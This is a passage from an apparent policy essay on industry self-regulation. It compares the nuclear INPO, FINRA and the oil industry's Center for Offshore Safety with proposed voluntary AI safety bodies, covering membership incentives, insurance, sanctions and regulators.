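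King and Lenox studied emissions, which are less relevant than accidents to a comparison with blowouts or AI. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants outside the programme. Perhaps members pressed one another harder to prevent accidents because an accident, unlike routine pollution, embarrasses the whole industry. The association also began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after the period King and Lenox studied.

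The Commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes that failed completely. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks join a programme in which they assessed their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by promising to follow their own action plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

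The Commission praised the Federal Aviation Administration for letting Boeing employees approve some technical work on the agency's behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, however, a congressional inquiry criticised the agency for delegating too much. Industry experts can supplement a regulator's staff, but the government still needs people who can check their work.

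### The Commission's plan for oil

The Commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO. Its staff would audit companies' safety cultures with help from experts on loan, share what they learned and compare each company with the best in the world. Companies would report their audit scores to their own boards and insurers. Members would have to adopt all the institute's safety standards promptly and make their contractors do the same. The institute would begin with the most dangerous operations, such as those in very deep wells and remote areas, and add others over time.

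The Commission wanted the safety institute kept separate from API because it objected to API's lobbying and thought a consensus-based association was badly suited to forcing rapid change. The government could get companies to join by making membership a condition of access to the seabed.

The Commission conceded that oil differs from nuclear power in several ways:

- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Drilling rigs move between wells with different geology, and their technology keeps changing.
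- The oil industry is more fragmented, with global companies, small independents and many contractors.
- Oil companies compete, so inspectors from a rival might see confidential technology.
- Executives would want assurance that cooperation on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.
- There are far more offshore facilities than nuclear sites, although the number of exploratory rigs is similar.

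Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, reports that officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". INPO may have created much of the unity that people now think it required. Confidential technology is a more serious obstacle. Ellis notes that utilities had almost no trade secrets and mostly served separate regions. Ellis also notes that oil, refining and medicine had all explored creating their own versions of INPO.

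### What the oil industry built

The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) inside API, against the Commission's advice, and gave it nothing comparable to INPO's inspection teams, grades or link to insurance.

Most companies did not join COS either. Membership fell from 20 companies in 2016 to 18 in March 2021, when nearly 80 operators and drilling contractors were working in US waters. Delimatsis and colleagues mention the annual fee and the duty to hand over audit data as possible deterrents. They also report that API members with offshore operations have had to join since 2015, which is hard to reconcile with such low membership. COS's director said "we'd love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

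The number of members has probably grown since API dropped its separate COS fee in 2021. Winter wrote in 2022 that "dozens" of COS members held safety management certificates. But members already covered about 75 per cent of offshore working hours that year, and the share had hardly risen by 2024. Bud's Offshore Energy lists the operators LLOG, Cantium, Walter and W&T among the non-members, along with the large drilling contractors Noble and Seadrill. No firm that runs platforms under contract had joined, nor had any operator in the Pacific or Alaska.

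The government never made membership in the Center for Offshore Safety a condition of a lease, so the center depends on companies that want to take part. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, by contrast, was able to pressure Philadelphia Electric because the company could not easily leave.

### Why membership has to be hard to leave

Simple algebra shows why shared reputation is not enough. Suppose *n* equal firms fund a safety body that costs *C* a year and saves each firm an average of *B* a year by making accidents less likely. If all the firms join, each pays *C*/*n*, so the body is worth having whenever *B* is greater than *C*/*n*.

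If one firm leaves and the body's budget and effectiveness both shrink by 1/*n*, the firm saves its fee of *C*/*n* and loses *B*/*n* in benefits. It gains by leaving whenever *B* is less than *C*.

With 26 utilities and a $99 million budget, INPO would be worthwhile for everyone if it saved each utility more than $3.8 million a year. But a utility would stay voluntarily only if INPO saved it more than $99 million a year. Between those figures, every utility would be better off with INPO than without it but would still be tempted to leave. The nuclear insurer removed that temptation, and federal law does the same for brokerages.

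The two thresholds are closer together when there are fewer firms. If six AI developers funded a body of the same size, each would need to gain $16.5 million for it to be worthwhile, and still $99 million to stay voluntarily. An accident could easily cost companies of their size tens of billions of dollars, so their gains might well exceed both thresholds. However, the model leaves out the market share a developer could gain by releasing an AI model while its rivals waited for an inspection.

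### What insurance can add

Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this carelessness. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover the riskiest. But insurers competing for business sometimes charge too little, or encourage customers to hide information that might be used against them in court.

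Liability alone works poorly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention would be worth to society.

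In 2010, federal law capped an offshore oil operator's liability for most spill damages at $75 million, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or broken a safety rule. Only a handful of companies could have paid for a disaster on the scale of that year's Macondo blowout. Congress considered raising the cap but hesitated because small operators said they could not afford the insurance.

Trout proposes a single specialist insurer for AI catastrophes, preferably owned by the developers, like the nuclear mutual. It would cover a few large companies for losses that ordinary policies exclude. Trout does not expect the insurer to form by itself, so he thinks the law would have to require the insurance and stop each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which may have influenced the proposal. Pricing is the harder problem, because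 an AI insurer would lack the decades of operating experience that nuclear insurers could draw on. It would have few losses to learn from and would depend heavily on its own inspectors.

### Seven conditions compared

The table scores each condition 2 if it is largely present in an industry, 1 if partly present and 0 if mostly absent. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a shared reputation cannot make up for a missing regulator.

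| Condition | Nuclear power (INPO) | Finance (FINRA) | Oil (COS) | AI (FMF, Joint Commitment, SAFA plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | 2: one accident threatens every plant | 1: scandals spread, but customers can switch firms | 2: the 2010 drilling moratorium also stopped careful firms | 1: public fear is shared, but no accident has yet halted the industry |
| Few firms | 2: 26 utilities | 0: more than 3,000 | 1: about 60 operators, plus contractors | 2: six signatories, though others are catching up |
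| Mandatory membership | 2: the insurer in effect requires it | 2: required by federal law | 0: many firms stay out | 0: voluntary |
| Sanctions | 2: peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | 2: fines, suspension, expulsion | 0: COS can drop auditors but cannot punish operators | 0: none announced |
| Insurance | 2: premiums reflect grades | 0: the investor compensation fund does not price conduct | 1: insurers price risk, but without COS grades | 0: no shared insurer |
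| Expert staff | 2: 400 people at industry pay | 2: a large professional staff | 1: API has the engineers, but COS runs no inspections | 1: most experts work for the developers |
| Strong regulator | 2: the NRC licenses plants and can close them | 2: the SEC can overrule FINRA, despite its failures | 1: many inspections, but little review of safety systems beforehand | 1: new powers in the EU and some states, no federal law |

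The oil industry's score for its regulator could change. The Interior Department reports more than 12,000 offshore inspections a year, and in July 2026 it ordered the head of the merged agency to expand and modernise the inspection programme and report back within a year. More inspections would help, but checking equipment takes different skills from judging whether a company's safety system works.

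FINRA scores 0 for the number of firms and for insurance, yet it has more formal power than INPO, so a law can apparently replace both. FINRA and INPO both have membership that companies cannot easily give up, penalties that companies fear, expert staff and a capable regulator. COS and the AI bodies lack the first two. Four industries are too few to prove that all of these are necessary, but Responsible Care's record on emissions fits the pattern.

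### Where AI differs from nuclear power and oil

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary schemes can serve an important function in AI. Critics of nuclear comparisons object that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect, changes faster and involves risks that experts still dispute. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use such comparisons, many about weapons and arms control, and argues that even finding out why a nuclear policy would fail in AI is useful.

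AI's main advantage is that it has few leading developers. Six chief executives can meet in person, as the utilities' leaders do, and a bad grade for any one company would be easy to notice. But the utilities could lend each other staff without losing customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see research that OpenAI could use. An AI body would probably need permanent inspectors who agreed not to join a developer for some time after leaving, and it would have to pay them very well.

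Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. A badly run reactor abroad could damage the industry's reputation, but a foreign AI developer can also take American companies' customers. Companies such as China's DeepSeek also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no inspector can recall a model once people have copies. Three years after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organises peer inspections across borders. This is an encouraging precedent, although the operators were not competing for the same customers.

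The government also has less to withhold from AI developers. An oil company needs a federal lease and a utility needs a reactor licence, but an AI developer generally needs neither to train a model in the United States. Officials could require membership of a safety body for federal contracts or for data centres on federal land, but that would influence only companies that want those things. A law requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, would give the government power closer to the NRC's.

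Measurement is also less developed in AI than in nuclear power. An unplanned reactor shutdown means much the same thing at every plant, while AI developers still disagree about how to measure a model's capabilities. But INPO's complaints about Peach Bottom mostly concerned supervision, accountability and managers who would not listen to bad news. An inspector could now grade an AI company on similar matters, such as whether it fixes the faults its staff report, whether a safety team can delay a release, and whether its monitoring systems catch planted examples of misconduct.

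Inspections every 24 months would be far too infrequent for frontier AI, because a developer could release several generations of models between visits and might make its most important decisions in days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and AI developers would probably need similar inspectors with permanent access to training runs and internal tests.

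Antitrust law usually lets competitors write safety standards together, but they take a legal risk if they use those standards to exclude a rival. In a 1982 case, the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers on one of its committees helped to discredit a boiler safety device that competed with one made by a volunteer's employer. SAFA's founders would face the same risk if they refused to certify a smaller developer or agreed among themselves to delay their models. FINRA has more protection because the SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties. Without a government supervisor, SAFA would take on more legal risk with every sanction it added.
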